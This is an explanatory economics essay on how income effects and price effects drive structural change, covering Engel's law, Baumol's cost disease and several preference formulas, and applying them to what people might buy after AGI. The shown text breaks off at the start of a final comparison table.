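# Income effects and price effects in what people would buy after AGI

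## Spending shares, income effects and price effects

As a country grows richer, its people spend a shrinking fraction of their money on food and a growing fraction on services, while the fraction spent on manufactured goods rises and then falls. The shares of workers in farming, manufacturing and services follow the same pattern. Economists call this structural change and explain it by income effects and price effects. People who become better off want a different mix of things, and changes in relative prices alter each good's share of the budget, even for people who are no better off.

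Both forces could affect spending after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots able to do all or nearly all the work that people now do for pay. If AGI makes most goods nearly free, the same money will buy far more, and almost every relative price will also change. Which of these two changes will decide what people spend their money on?

How price and income effects shift spending matters for wages and wealth because every dollar spent is income for someone. A dollar spent on a nurse's time becomes mostly wages, while a dollar spent on the output of a fully automated factory goes to whoever owns the factory, its land and the designs it uses. Price changes move spending toward or away from whatever has stayed expensive, whether or not the rich especially like it. Rising incomes instead move spending toward whatever richer people choose, which may be concerts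 or more machine-made products. If the gains go mainly to a few owners of capital, their tastes will largely determine this income effect.

### A sector that grew while its share shrank

American farming is the usual example of structural change. Agriculture employed 41 percent of the American workforce in 1900, 21.5 percent in 1930, 4 percent in 1970 and 1.9 percent in 2000, according to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005), a history from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). In 2024 about 2.25 million people worked in agriculture, forestry and fishing, according to FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2025). That is equal to a little over 1 percent of the roughly 170 million jobs the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts in the whole economy. Farming's share of GDP also fell, from 7.7 percent in 1930 to 0.7 percent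 in 2002.

Farm output in 2023 was 210 percent above its 1948 level, according to USDA's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*, even though farms used 76 percent less labor and 28 percent less land. Machinery, chemicals, and better seeds and breeds made up for the reduced labor and land. Kassel, MacDonald and Wang (2008), in *Productivity Growth Drives Expanded Agricultural Production*, found that farm prices rose less than half as fast as prices across the economy between 1948 and 2004. A sector's share of spending is its price times its quantity, divided by total spending. Farm output tripled, but its relative price fell and the rest of the economy much more than tripled, so farming's share fell.

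Household budgets changed in the same way, though less drastically. Food took 42.5 percent of American household spending in 1901 and 13.1 percent in 2002–03, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Spending on food* (2006). Food's share fell less than farming's partly because most of what people pay for food no longer goes to farms. USDA's *Food Prices and Spending* (2026) estimates that, of a typical dollar Americans spent on domestically produced food in 2024, crop and livestock producers together received 5.8 cents, while restaurants and other food services received 38.6 cents. Since 1997 the share of disposable income spent on food at home has fallen from 6.1 to 4.8 percent, while the share spent on food away from home has risen from 4.3 to 4.9 percent. Some of the move from goods to services has therefore happened within food spending, where figures for broad sectors do not show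 it.

### Measuring how demand responds

A good's spending share is the fraction of total consumption spending that goes to it. The average American household spent $10,633 on food in 2025 out of $81,905 in all, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026), so food's share was 13.0 percent.

An Engel curve shows how spending on a good varies with how well off households are. It is named after the German statistician Ernst Engel, who found in 1857 that richer families devote a smaller share of their budgets to food. This was still true in 2024, when the poorest fifth of American households spent $5,498 on food, the middle fifth $9,097 and the richest fifth $16,989, according to USDA. Divided by each group's total spending, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2025), these amounts give food shares of 15.7, 13.6 and 11.3 percent.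 As a share of income, food spending falls much more steeply, from 33.0 percent for the poorest fifth to 6.4 percent for the richest, mostly because households at the bottom spend more than their yearly income and households at the top spend much less than theirs. Using shares of total spending keeps saving out of the comparison.

Income elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity of a good bought when total spending rises by 1 percent and prices stay the same. If a household spends 10 percent more and buys 5 percent more food, its income elasticity for food is 0.5. Economists call a good a necessity if its elasticity is below 1 and a luxury if its elasticity is above 1, regardless of whether people need it. If a good starts at 20 percent of the budget, that 10 percent rise in spending lowers its share to 19.1 percent if its elasticity is 0.5 and raises it to 20.9 percent if its elasticity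 is 1.5.

In 2024, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall and 3.1 times as much on food, which implies an elasticity of food spending of roughly 0.77. This probably overstates how much the quantity of food rises with total spending, since richer households buy more expensive food and tend to have more people to feed. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas makes the same comparison with 2022 data and finds ratios well above 4.3 for dining out, entertainment and education, which makes them luxuries in the economist's sense.

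If every good had an income elasticity of exactly 1, nothing would be a luxury or a necessity, and preferences would be homothetic: a household that spends $20 of its $100 on food would spend $40 out of $200. With nonhomothetic preferences the mix changes as the budget grows, so the same household might spend $30 out of $200. The economist Philip Trammell points out in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that modelers of the whole economy often assume homothetic preferences so that they can treat consumption as a single quantity. The assumption matters a good deal for forecasts because it rules out any tendency for richer people to shift toward goods that take a lot of human work.

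A separate measure, the elasticity of substitution (σ), describes responses to prices. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities bought of two goods when the ratio of their prices changes by 1 percent and the buyer's well-being stays the same. Suppose a household splits its budget equally between two goods, and the price of one halves. If σ is 0.5, its purchases of the cheaper good rise by 41 percent relative to the other. That is too little to offset the lower price, so the cheaper good's share of spending falls from 50 to 41 percent. If σ is 2, relative purchases quadruple and the share rises to 67 percent. If σ is 1, the shares do not change.

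The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work; the rest goes to owners of capital, land and firms. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put it at about 60 percent in an interview with Imas and Trammell. A falling labor share doesn't necessarily mean falling wages. If an economy grew tenfold, from $100 to $1,000, while its labor share fell from 60 to 20 percent, total pay would rise from $60 to $200. Trammell's forecast is about the share, and he takes no position on whether wages will rise.

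### One price fall, two effects

The phrase "price effect" causes much of the confusion about structural change. When food gets cheaper, its price falls relative to other things. But everyone who buys food also becomes better off, because they can buy everything they bought before and have money left over. Cheaper food therefore has both a price effect and an income effect. Someone who says farming declined because "food got cheap, so people bought other things" could mean either.

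Economists separate price effects from income effects with a thought experiment. They imagine that the price of a good falls and that the household loses just enough money to be as well off as before. The resulting change in its spending is the price effect. They then imagine giving the money back, and the further change is the income effect.

In an invented example, a household with $100 always buys 20 units of food, whatever the price, and spends a quarter of what is left on more food and three quarters on services. In symbols, it maximizes (f − 20)^¼ × s^¾, where f is units of food and s is units of services. Both goods cost $1 a unit at first, and then the price of food halves.

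| Situation | Budget | Food bought | Services bought | Food's spending share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price fall | $100.00 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 40.0% |
| Food at half price, well-being unchanged | $77.27 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 34.7% |
| Food at half price, full budget | $100.00 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 32.5% |

At the new prices, the household needs only $77.27 to be as well off as before, so cheaper food is worth $22.73 to it. Food's share of spending falls by 7.5 percentage points. The price effect accounts for 5.3 of those points, which is how much the share would fall if the household were no better off, and the income effect accounts for the other 2.2. Both effects lead the household to buy more food, and Americans also bought more food while farming shrank.

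The split depends on the order of the steps. If the household first gets richer at the old prices, it would need $127.03 to be as well off as the price cut will make it. At that budget, food's share would be 36.8 percent, so the income effect becomes 3.2 points and the price effect 4.3. Neither order is wrong, so any published figure for how much of structural change comes from income reflects the method as well as the data.

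The income gain from a price fall is larger the more of the budget the good takes up. When food took over 40 percent of American budgets, halving its price would have been worth more than 20 percent of spending; at 13 percent, it is worth perhaps 7 percent. AGI would be the extreme case, since it could cut the price of most things at once. If the goods that now take 90 percent of a household's budget became free, the household could buy everything it bought before with a tenth of its money. Most of its gain would then come from lower prices, not from a raise or dividend. This assumes that the household's money income holds up, which is in doubt for people who live on their wages.

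### The premise about AGI

Forecasts of what people would buy after AGI are conditional on AI and robots being able to do all or nearly all paid work. They don't predict whether or when that will happen. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) address the timing in *The Economics of Intelligence*, arguing that the economy will be transformed only when AI agents become good at coordinating with one another as well as at individual skills. When announcing the work, Imas said that the abilities of AI agents had grown exponentially while the wider economy seemed almost unchanged.

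A good is "nearly free" when it takes almost no human work to produce, so that its price falls toward the cost of the materials, energy and machine time that go into it. Those inputs may stay scarce, and Imas allows that land, energy and computing power could absorb a great deal of income. Trammell told Patel that in a sense nothing has yet been fully automated, because people still do a lot of the work further up every supply chain: even for computers and electronics, owners of capital receive only about half of the value once those earlier stages are counted. Full automation is also where the comparison with farming is weakest, because when tractors replaced farmhands, factories and offices still had work that machines could not do. Under the premise of AGI, the only work left that machines cannot do is work whose value depends on a person doing it, such as a live concert.

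Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, and Trammell, who heads economics at the research organization Epoch, disagree about how much such work will amount to. Imas expects that as commodities become cheap and people become richer, spending will shift toward goods and services in which a person's involvement is part of the value. He relies partly on an estimate that income effects account for over three quarters of past structural change. He claims only that the labor share will not go to zero, not that it will hold up. Trammell accepts that both effects push in this direction. In a comment under Imas's essay, he objects that they apply when people get richer but the goods for sale stay the same, whereas advanced AI will also invent new goods. He notes that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and that people are now hundreds of times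 richer, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero. Imas accepts the logic. He told Patel that the labor share does go to zero if machine-made goods multiply fast enough and human-provided ones do not. He considers it an open question how fast they will multiply, and economists do not yet have the data on consumer demand needed to answer it.

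## How a fall in relative prices moves spending

### Why live music keeps getting more expensive

Labor is only a means to the product in some jobs, such as making air conditioners, and is the product itself in others, such as performing music. People who buy an air conditioner don't know or care how many hours of work went into it, so its maker can keep cutting those hours. But a half-hour horn quintet takes five musicians a total of two and a half hours, and critics and audiences would object to a version that took less. William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) used this contrast to explain why theaters, colleges and city governments kept getting more expensive to run. Economists who explain structural change by prices still start from his argument.

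Baumol's model has two sectors. Output per hour grows steadily in the "progressive" sector and stays constant in the stagnant one. Wages are the only cost, and both sectors pay the same, because otherwise workers would leave for the better-paid one. Suppose productivity in the progressive sector and wages in both sectors grow by 2 percent a year. A factory worker then earns 2 percent more each year and produces 2 percent more, so the labor cost of an air conditioner stays the same. A horn player also earns 2 percent more each year but takes just as long to play a quintet, so the quintet costs 2 percent more. After a century, the quintet costs about seven times as much relative to the air conditioner. Economists call this rise in relative cost Baumol's cost disease.

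Baumol considered two ways buyers might respond. If they keep spending the same share of their money on each sector, they buy less and less of the stagnant sector's output relative to the other's. If they keep buying the two outputs in a fixed ratio, the stagnant sector needs an ever larger share of the workforce. Starting from an even split of workers and the same 2 percent growth, it would employ 88 percent of them after a century, and growth in total output would slow from 1 percent a year to about a quarter of 1 percent.

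Baumol saw retailing and higher education absorbing a growing share of national resources, while theaters were losing audiences and stately homes had become hard to sell even to the wealthy. He attributed the growth of retailing and education to demand that responds weakly to price or strongly to income. The first is a price effect and the second is an income effect, so rising spending on colleges is not, by itself, evidence of a price effect.

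Baumol's argument also depends on the horn player being able to work in the factory. If machines did all the factory's work, no factory would bid for her time. The price of a concert would then depend on how many people wanted to perform and how much audiences would pay. Concerts could still become very expensive relative to machine-made goods, because those goods would be nearly free, but not because of rising factory wages.

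### The rule for spending shares

In *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, Ngai and Pissarides (2004) extended Baumol's argument to any number of sectors and added capital. In their model, all sectors combine capital and labor in the same way and differ only in how fast their productivity grows. Every good has an income elasticity of 1, so there are no income effects on spending shares, which change only when relative prices change.

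Relative prices mirror relative productivity. If productivity grows by 3 percent a year in goods and by 1 percent in services, services become 2 percent more expensive relative to goods each year. The elasticity of substitution, σ, links those prices to the quantities bought:

q₁/q₂ = k × (p₁/p₂)^(−σ)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the quantities of the two goods, p₁ and p₂ are their prices, and k is a constant that reflects tastes. Spending is price times quantity, so multiplying both sides by p₁/p₂ gives the ratio of the two goods' spending, which is also the ratio of their spending shares:

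(p₁q₁)/(p₂q₂) = k × (p₁/p₂)^(1−σ)

A good that becomes relatively cheaper loses spending share when σ is below 1 and gains it when σ is above 1, because the exponent changes sign at σ = 1.

Among sectors that produce only for consumption, each one's share of workers is proportional to its share of consumer spending. In the example with goods and services, if σ is 0.3, spending and employment in services both rise by 1.4 percent a year relative to goods, while the quantity of services bought falls by 0.6 percent a year relative to goods. If each starts at half of spending, services reach 67 percent after 50 years, and the quantity of services bought relative to goods is about a quarter lower.

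Now suppose that two goods start at half of spending each and one becomes 100 times cheaper relative to the other.

| σ | Quantity of the cheaper good, relative to the other | Its share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 1% |
| 0.26 | 3.3 times as much | 3% |
| 0.57 | 14 times as much | 12% |
| 1 | 100 times as much | 50% |
| 2 | 10,000 times as much | 99% |

The values 0.26 and 0.57 are estimates from research on past structural change. Both are below 1, but a σ of 0.57 leaves the cheaper good with about four times the share of spending that a σ of 0.26 does. The final share also depends on the starting share. If σ were 0.57, a good that began at 90 percent of spending would still take 55 percent after the same price fall.

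The rule depends only on relative prices. If AI made both goods 100 times cheaper, the price effect on their shares would be zero. Spending on human work therefore depends on how readily people accept machine-made things in its place. If a recording or a robot band is a close substitute for a concert, σ is above 1 for that pair, and cheaper machine-made music shifts spending away from musicians. Baumol had already noticed that the mass media created close substitutes for live performance and greatly raised productivity in performance.

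When σ is below 1, workers who make consumer goods gradually move to the sector with the slowest productivity growth, which in the limit employs all of them. Sectors that supply machines and materials keep a stable share of the workforce. Unlike Baumol, Ngai and Pissarides find in their model that growth can stay constant throughout this shift. They attribute the difference to including capital, which Baumol left out for simplicity. They also measure total output in units of manufactured goods, and manufacturing productivity keeps growing at its own rate however many people work elsewhere.

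### Price changes that come from investment

Relative prices can change even if technology improves at the same rate everywhere. *Capital Deepening and Nonbalanced Economic Growth* (Acemoglu and Guerrieri, 2008) starts from the fact that industries differ in how much capital they use. In the United States, owners of capital receive about 77 percent of the value added in utilities and 10 percent in educational services. When capital per worker rises, which economists call capital deepening, output rises more in the industries that rely most on capital.

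Acemoglu and Guerrieri sorted American industries into two groups of roughly equal value, with capital shares averaging 28 and 48 percent. If capital per worker doubled in both, output per worker would rise by about 21 percent in the first group and 39 percent in the second. The second group's goods would become relatively plentiful, so their relative price would fall. With σ below 1, it would fall by more than enough to offset the extra quantity, so spending and workers would move toward the first group, which relies more on labor.

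The data for 1948 to 2005 fit this pattern. The quantity produced by the capital-intensive group rose from 0.85 to 1.01 times that of the other group, while its employment fell from 1.03 to 0.80 times the other's. Acemoglu and Guerrieri estimated σ at 0.76 by comparing how the values and quantities of the two groups moved together. With that value, their model reproduced nearly all of the change in relative output but only a sixth to a third of the shift in employment. A σ of 0.56 would have produced a larger shift in employment, but still one much smaller than the real shift.

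They were not trying to explain the move from farming to manufacturing to services, and they left farming and government out of the data. They also accepted that income effects "undoubtedly" matter. The mechanism is still relevant to AGI because AI systems and robots are capital. A surge of investment in them would make the things they can produce cheaper relative to the things they can't, even without further inventions.

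### What happened in American industries

William Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions more directly in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), using data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. He asked whether industries with slow productivity growth also had faster-rising prices, slower-growing output and faster-growing employment. He found that when one industry's productivity grew a percentage point faster than another's, its prices rose almost a point more slowly. Buyers therefore received most of the gains from technical progress, as the first step of the price argument requires. The real output of industries with slow productivity growth also fell relative to the rest.

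The evidence on jobs was more mixed. Outside manufacturing, hours and employment tended to grow more slowly in industries with fast productivity growth, as Baumol would expect. Manufacturing did not follow this pattern, possibly because manufacturers who cut prices can take customers from foreign competitors, so demand for one country's products responds strongly to price even if world demand for manufactured goods does not.

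Nordhaus also found that stagnant industries' share of the economy had grown, which had lowered overall productivity growth by slightly more than half a percentage point a year. The slowdown that Baumol predicted did happen, but it came nowhere near stopping growth.

### Weak links

Recent models of AI and economic growth apply the same condition, σ below 1, to production. They treat output as the result of many tasks and assume that the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, show that when a machine gets better at its task, the economy does more of that task but the task's share of GDP falls. They connect this to Baumol's cost disease.

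As long as people still do some tasks, better machines reduce capital's share of income and raise labor's, unless machines also take over more tasks. In Jones and Liu's model, capital's share equals the fraction of tasks that machines do, divided by an index of how productive those machines are. If machines do 48 percent of tasks and the index is 1.2, capital receives 40 percent of income. If the index rises to 1.5, capital's share falls to 32 percent. To keep it at 40 percent, machines would have to spread to 60 percent of tasks.

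Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". (Liu's co-author is Benjamin Jones.) They set σ at 0.3, which makes the links very weak. Suppose that tasks accounting for 90 percent of costs became free and unlimited, while people went on doing the other 10 percent as before. Total output would rise by a factor of only 2.7. If wages were the only cost and every displaced worker moved into the remaining tasks, it would rise by a factor of about 27.

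Jones and Tonetti's case for a low σ is indirect. Most estimates of how easily firms replace labor with capital fall between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ, because firms replace labor partly by automating new tasks, and that adds to the measured elasticity. They also point out that computers' share of American income has fallen since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously.

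Jones and Tonetti used this framework to estimate that the United States would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) up to 2023 if no more tasks had been automated after 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Most of the benefit of better machines therefore came from using them for more tasks. The figure relies on an estimate of which tasks were automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti got by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and call "heroic".

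They then ran the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but growth explodes only once the last weak links have been automated. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects growth to accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

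Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to this assumption. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, disputes the dates. He expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, because he expects automation to come sooner. These objections are separate, since someone could accept a σ of 0.3 and still expect an early explosion if AI were about to take over nearly every task.

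If AGI can do every task that people can, the remaining weak links will mainly be in work that buyers want a person to do. If more machine-made goods are a poor substitute for that work, spending will concentrate there, as Baumol described. This depends on consumers' elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two. Estimates of how well machines replace workers inside a firm provide little evidence about it.

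### Prices alone predict the wrong quantities

The price rule is hard to reconcile with data on the quantities households buy. A sector's nominal share is its share of the money people spend. Its real share values quantities at fixed prices, so it changes only when the amounts bought change. In the example with σ at 0.57, the cheaper good's nominal share falls from 50 to 12 percent, but people buy 14 times as much of it relative to the other good. Valued at the original prices, its share rises from 50 to 93 percent. With price effects alone and σ between 0 and 1, the two shares always move in opposite directions.

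For the broad sectors of the economy, real and nominal shares mostly move in the same direction. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) describes this as a robust feature of the data. According to Mestieri's lecture slides, *Structural Transformation*, every price-based theory gets this wrong when σ is below 1. In American farming, for example, both the price and the quantity of output have fallen relative to the rest of the economy since 1948. A fall in relative price can't produce that on its own, whatever the value of σ, because even at σ = 0 the relative quantity would stay the same.

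Ngai and Pissarides read the evidence differently. They cite Kravis, Heston and Summers, who found that real consumption shares change much less over time than nominal ones. A small σ gives this result, because people then barely change the quantities they buy, and prices account for nearly all the change in spending. Ngai and Pissarides also cite Falvey and Gemmell, who compared countries and found that the real share of services falls very gradually as income rises. Both findings fit the price explanation for manufacturing versus services, and Ngai and Pissarides say the Kravis evidence favors it there, but neither finding supports it for farming.

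Prices seem to explain a good deal when industries are sorted by their technology, and less when they are sorted into agriculture, manufacturing and services, whose products also meet different wants. In Acemoglu and Guerrieri's two groups of industries, the quantity of capital-intensive output rises while its relative value falls, as the price rule predicts. Nordhaus also found that stagnant industries became more expensive and produced relatively less.

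The price rule also cannot account for the full decline in spending on goods relative to services. Mestieri cites Buera and Kaboski's finding that this spending ratio has fallen faster than the price of goods relative to services. Under the price rule, the spending ratio can fall at most in proportion to the price ratio, and it does so only at σ = 0, when people buy goods and services in fixed proportions whatever the prices.

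## How a rise in income moves spending

Income effects can explain why Americans bought relatively less food even as it got cheaper, but price effects alone can't. The oldest evidence for income effects is Engel's law, the finding that food's share of spending falls as people get richer.

In *A Theory of Structural Change That Can Fit the Data*, Alder, Boppart and Müller report that food for the home fell from 41 percent of American consumers' spending in 1900 to 7 percent in 2014, while services rose from 34 to 67 percent. Manufactured goods rose from 24 percent to a peak of 39 percent in 1950, then fell to 26 percent. The shares changed in much the same way in Britain, Canada and Australia.

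Engel's law gives only the direction of the income effect. To say how strong the effect is, or whether it ever stops, economists have to choose a formula for people's preferences. The choice matters most for people far richer than anyone in the data.

### A fixed need for food

The usual explanation for the decline of farm work was that technology improved faster in farming than in services. In *Beyond Balanced Growth*, Kongsamut, Rebelo and Xie (1997) argued that the shift happened because the sectors' products have different income elasticities, and that faster progress in farming was neither necessary nor sufficient to produce it. The published version (2001) combines this shift of workers with steady growth in the whole economy.

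Their model uses Stone-Geary preferences, in which people need a minimum amount of food:

well-being = (food − f₀)^a × (manufactures)^m × (services + s₀)^s

Here f₀ is the subsistence amount of food, s₀ is an amount of services that people have without buying any, and the exponents a, m and s add up to 1. Kongsamut and colleagues assume that relative prices never change and that f₀ and s₀ would cost the same. The spending shares are then:

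food share = a + (cost of f₀ ÷ total spending)

manufactures share = m

services share = s − (cost of s₀ ÷ total spending)

The income effect comes entirely from the terms divided by total spending, so it shrinks as people get richer. The household that always bought 20 units of food in the earlier example has preferences of this type. With food at $1 a unit, its food share falls from 40 percent of a $100 budget to 26.5 percent of a $1,000 budget and 25.2 percent of a $10,000 budget. Over the same budgets, its income elasticity for food rises from 0.63 to 0.94 to 0.99. By then food is hardly a necessity in the economist's sense, and more income barely changes the mix of spending.

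Mestieri lists several ways the 2001 model conflicts with the evidence. In the model, manufacturing's share can never rise and then fall, and people in very poor countries buy no services, though in reality they do. The model also assumes that f₀ and s₀ cost the same, which ties people's tastes to the productivity of farms and service firms. Ngai and Pissarides objected to that link.

Later versions let prices change and drop some of these restrictions, but the income effect still fades. When Alder and colleagues fitted such a version to their four countries, the best fit always set the subsistence level of food at the maximum they allowed, which was the lowest food consumption in the data. Matching the later decades would have required a subsistence level above what some people were eating. In Canada, food's share fell by 16.0 percentage points between 1950 and 2014, but the fitted formula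 gives a fall of only 10.5 points. The failure is less obvious over shorter periods. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi found that Stone-Geary preferences match American spending since the Second World War.

### A share that keeps falling at the same rate

Boppart (2013), in *Structural change and the Kaldor facts in a growth model*, shows that the share of American spending that goes to goods rather than services has fallen by about 1 percent a year since the Second World War (1 percent of its own level, not one percentage point). The share fell at about the same rate in every fifth of households by income, and richer households always spent a smaller share on goods.

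He used a formula from a family called PIGL ("price-independent generalized linear") preferences, which Muellbauer introduced in the 1970s. It gives the goods share directly:

goods share = β × (Pₛ/e)^r × (P_g/Pₛ)^γ

Here e is a person's total spending, P_g and P_s are the prices of goods and services, and β is a constant. The exponent γ determines how the share spent on goods responds to relative prices, and r determines how it responds to income. If spending rises by 1 percent and prices stay the same, that share falls by r percent, whether the person is poor or rich.

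Boppart estimated r from survey data on 164,628 American households. A household that buys a car during the survey quarter looks both unusually rich and unusually fond of goods, which would hide the income effect. He avoided this by using households' yearly income to predict their spending. His preferred value of r is about 0.22, and his separate estimates for each year were between 0.20 and 0.25 in all but two years.

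With an r of 0.22, the income elasticity of goods is 0.78 at every level of income. Each tenfold rise in spending cuts the goods share to 60 percent of what it was. The American share was 34 percent in 2011, so it would fall to 20 percent after one tenfold rise and 12 percent after two. The share approaches zero even though people keep buying more goods.

In Boppart's formula, the share of total spending that goes to goods also depends on how income is distributed. Under Stone-Geary preferences, all households above subsistence divide an extra dollar in the same way, so moving money from one to another leaves total spending on each good unchanged. Under Boppart's formula, if two people each spend $100, with 34 percent going to goods, shifting $90 from one to the other lowers their combined goods share to 31 percent. If AGI's gains went mainly to a few owners of capital, the goods share would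 fall by more than it would from the rise in average income alone.

The formula's main weakness is that it allows only two groups of products with different income elasticities. Food and manufactured goods have to be in the same group, so the formula can't explain why manufacturing rose while food declined.

### Adding an income term to the price rule

Nonhomothetic CES preferences keep the price rule's constant elasticity of substitution, σ, and add an income effect for any number of goods. Hanoch studied them in 1975, and Comin and colleagues built them into a model of economic growth. In Mestieri's notation, well-being C is the number that makes this sum over all goods equal 1:

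Σ (Cᵢ / C^εᵢ)^((σ−1)/σ) = 1

Cᵢ is the quantity of good i, and εᵢ is a parameter that sets how demand for that good responds to income. Mestieri then works out the cheapest way to reach a given level of well-being when total spending is E. Good i's share of spending turns out to be:

shareᵢ = (pᵢ × C^εᵢ / E)^(1−σ)

Well-being enters this equation in the same place as the price. As people become better off, they spend as if the price of good i had been multiplied by C^εᵢ. When σ is below 1, goods that become more expensive gain spending share, so goods with a high ε gain share as people get richer. Dividing one good's share by another's and taking logarithms gives the equation that researchers estimate:

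log(shareᵢ/shareⱼ) = (1−σ) × log(pᵢ/pⱼ) + (1−σ) × (εᵢ−εⱼ) × log C + constant

The first term is the price rule, and the term with log C adds the income effect. Nobody can observe C, but Comin and colleagues show how to calculate it from a household's total spending, the price of manufactured goods and the share of spending that goes to those goods.

They estimated the equation on American household surveys from 1999 to 2010. They set ε to 1 for manufactured goods, because only the ratios between the ε values affect what people buy. In their simplest specification, σ is 0.26, and ε is 0.20 for food and 1.65 for services. With these numbers, doubling the price of services relative to food raises the ratio of services spending to food spending by 67 percent. Doubling well-being at fixed prices, which takes about 2.6 times as much total spending, raises that ratio by 110 percent.

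In the matching equation for quantities, the price term becomes −σ × log(pᵢ/pⱼ), while the income term stays the same. Rising income therefore lowers both food's relative share and its relative quantity, and a strong enough income term outweighs the extra food people buy because it is cheaper. Mestieri reports that the correlation across countries between the real and nominal ratios of agriculture to manufacturing is 0.95. The fitted model produces 0.93, although it was not fitted to match that correlation. For services relative to manufacturing, the correlation is 0.80 in the data and 0.71 in the model.

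The roundabout definition of C also avoids tying income elasticities to price elasticities. Adding up the benefit from each good separately, as Stone-Geary preferences do, would be simpler, but it forces goods with high income elasticities to have high price elasticities too, which economists call Pigou's law. A researcher who uses such a formula can't find that people respond strongly to income and weakly to prices, even if they do. Deaton argued in 1974 that the assumption badly distorts measurement. Nonhomothetic CES lets researchers use data to estimate σ and the ε's separately, though σ has to be the same for every pair of goods.

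### Why a luxury can stop being one

Under nonhomothetic CES, the income elasticity of a good is:

income elasticity = σ + (1 − σ) × (ε of the good ÷ average ε)

The average weights each good by its share of the household's spending. The American households in the survey spent about 12 percent of their budgets on food, 27 percent on manufactured goods and 61 percent on services, so their average ε was 1.30. This gives income elasticities of 0.37 for food, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services.

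As people get richer, services take up more of the budget, which raises the average ε toward 1.65, the value for services. The ratio in the formula then approaches 1, and so does the elasticity. It must, because a household that spends nearly all its money on services can't keep raising that spending faster than its total spending. The table uses the same estimates and holds prices fixed.

| Total spending | Food share | Manufactures share | Services share | Income elasticity of services |
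|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12% | 27% | 61% | 1.20 |
| 10 times | 3% | 16% | 81% | 1.07 |
| 100 times | 0.6% | 9% | 90% | 1.03 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 5% | 95% | 1.01 |

By the last row, services are barely a luxury, with an income elasticity only slightly above 1. The household's preferences haven't changed, and the income effect continues. The elasticities of food and manufactured goods settle near 0.35 and 0.71, well below 1, so their shares keep shrinking as long as spending grows. If relative prices also change, a different sector could end up with most of the spending.

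The same formula can turn manufactured goods from a luxury into a necessity. Using one set of ε's estimated from 39 countries, Comin and colleagues calculated that manufactured goods had an income elasticity of 1.15 in Tanzania in 2000 and 0.95 in the Netherlands. In a poor country food takes up so much of the budget that manufacturing gains more from food's decline than it loses to services. At fixed prices, manufacturing's share rises as long as

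(ε of manufactures − ε of food) × food share > (ε of services − ε of manufactures) × services share

With the American household estimates and Alder and colleagues' spending shares, the left side of the formula is 0.33 in 1900 and the right side is 0.22, so manufacturing's share should have been rising. In 1950 the left side is 0.18 and the right side is 0.25, so the share should already have been falling. It actually peaked in about 1950, so the formula puts the peak somewhat early, but it leaves out the price changes of those years.

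Under nonhomothetic CES, the ranking of goods by income elasticity can't change. If σ is below 1, the good with the higher ε has the higher elasticity at every level of income. Alder and colleagues' estimates suggest that the ranking did change in the United States. They find that in the early 20th century manufactured goods were a strong luxury and services a slight necessity. Services later became a luxury, and manufactured goods became a necessity after the 1970s.

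To allow for this, they use a more flexible class of preferences:

well-being = ((1−r)/r) × (e/B − A)^r − D

B is a price index, A represents subsistence needs, and D is another term that depends on relative prices. Without D the formula reduces to Stone-Geary preferences, and without A it reduces to PIGL. When prices are fixed and spending is well above subsistence, a good's share of spending is roughly:

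share = long-run share + x/e + y/e^r

The numbers x and y differ between goods and can be positive or negative. Suppose that for manufactured goods x is negative and y is positive. At low incomes the x term dominates, and the share of spending on these goods rises as that term shrinks toward zero. The y term shrinks more slowly, so it dominates at higher incomes, and the share falls. A good can therefore gain share for decades and then lose it, even if prices don't change.

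The extra flexibility improves the fit more in some countries than in others. For Canada, the fitted formula gives a 15.6-point fall in food's share between 1950 and 2014, close to the actual 16.0. The formula's typical error on food's share over the whole period is 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for Stone-Geary. For the United States, the corresponding errors are 3.2 and 3.3 points, so the improvement there comes mainly from manufacturing. Alder and colleagues compare their class with Stone-Geary and PIGL preferences but not with nonhomothetic CES. In Comin and colleagues' own comparison across 39 countries, nonhomothetic CES explains 29 percent of the variation in employment shares that remains after removing each country's averages, compared with 14 percent for Stone-Geary and 13 percent for PIGL.

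As spending grows without limit, shares in the flexible class approach constants, because both x/e and y/e^r go to zero. This may take a very long time. With the American estimate of r, 0.37, a tenfold rise in spending shrinks the y term by only 57 percent, compared with 90 percent for a subsistence term.

### How much of the forecast comes from the formula

Suppose economists agree that goods take 34 percent of consumer spending today, that their income elasticity is 0.78, and that prices will stay constant. They still have to choose a formula to predict what people will buy when they are much richer. This table shows the share of spending that goes to goods under three formulas, all of which match today's share and elasticity at the start (the nonhomothetic CES column uses a σ of 0.26).

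| Total spending | Stone-Geary | PIGL (Boppart) | Nonhomothetic CES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 34% | 34% | 34% |
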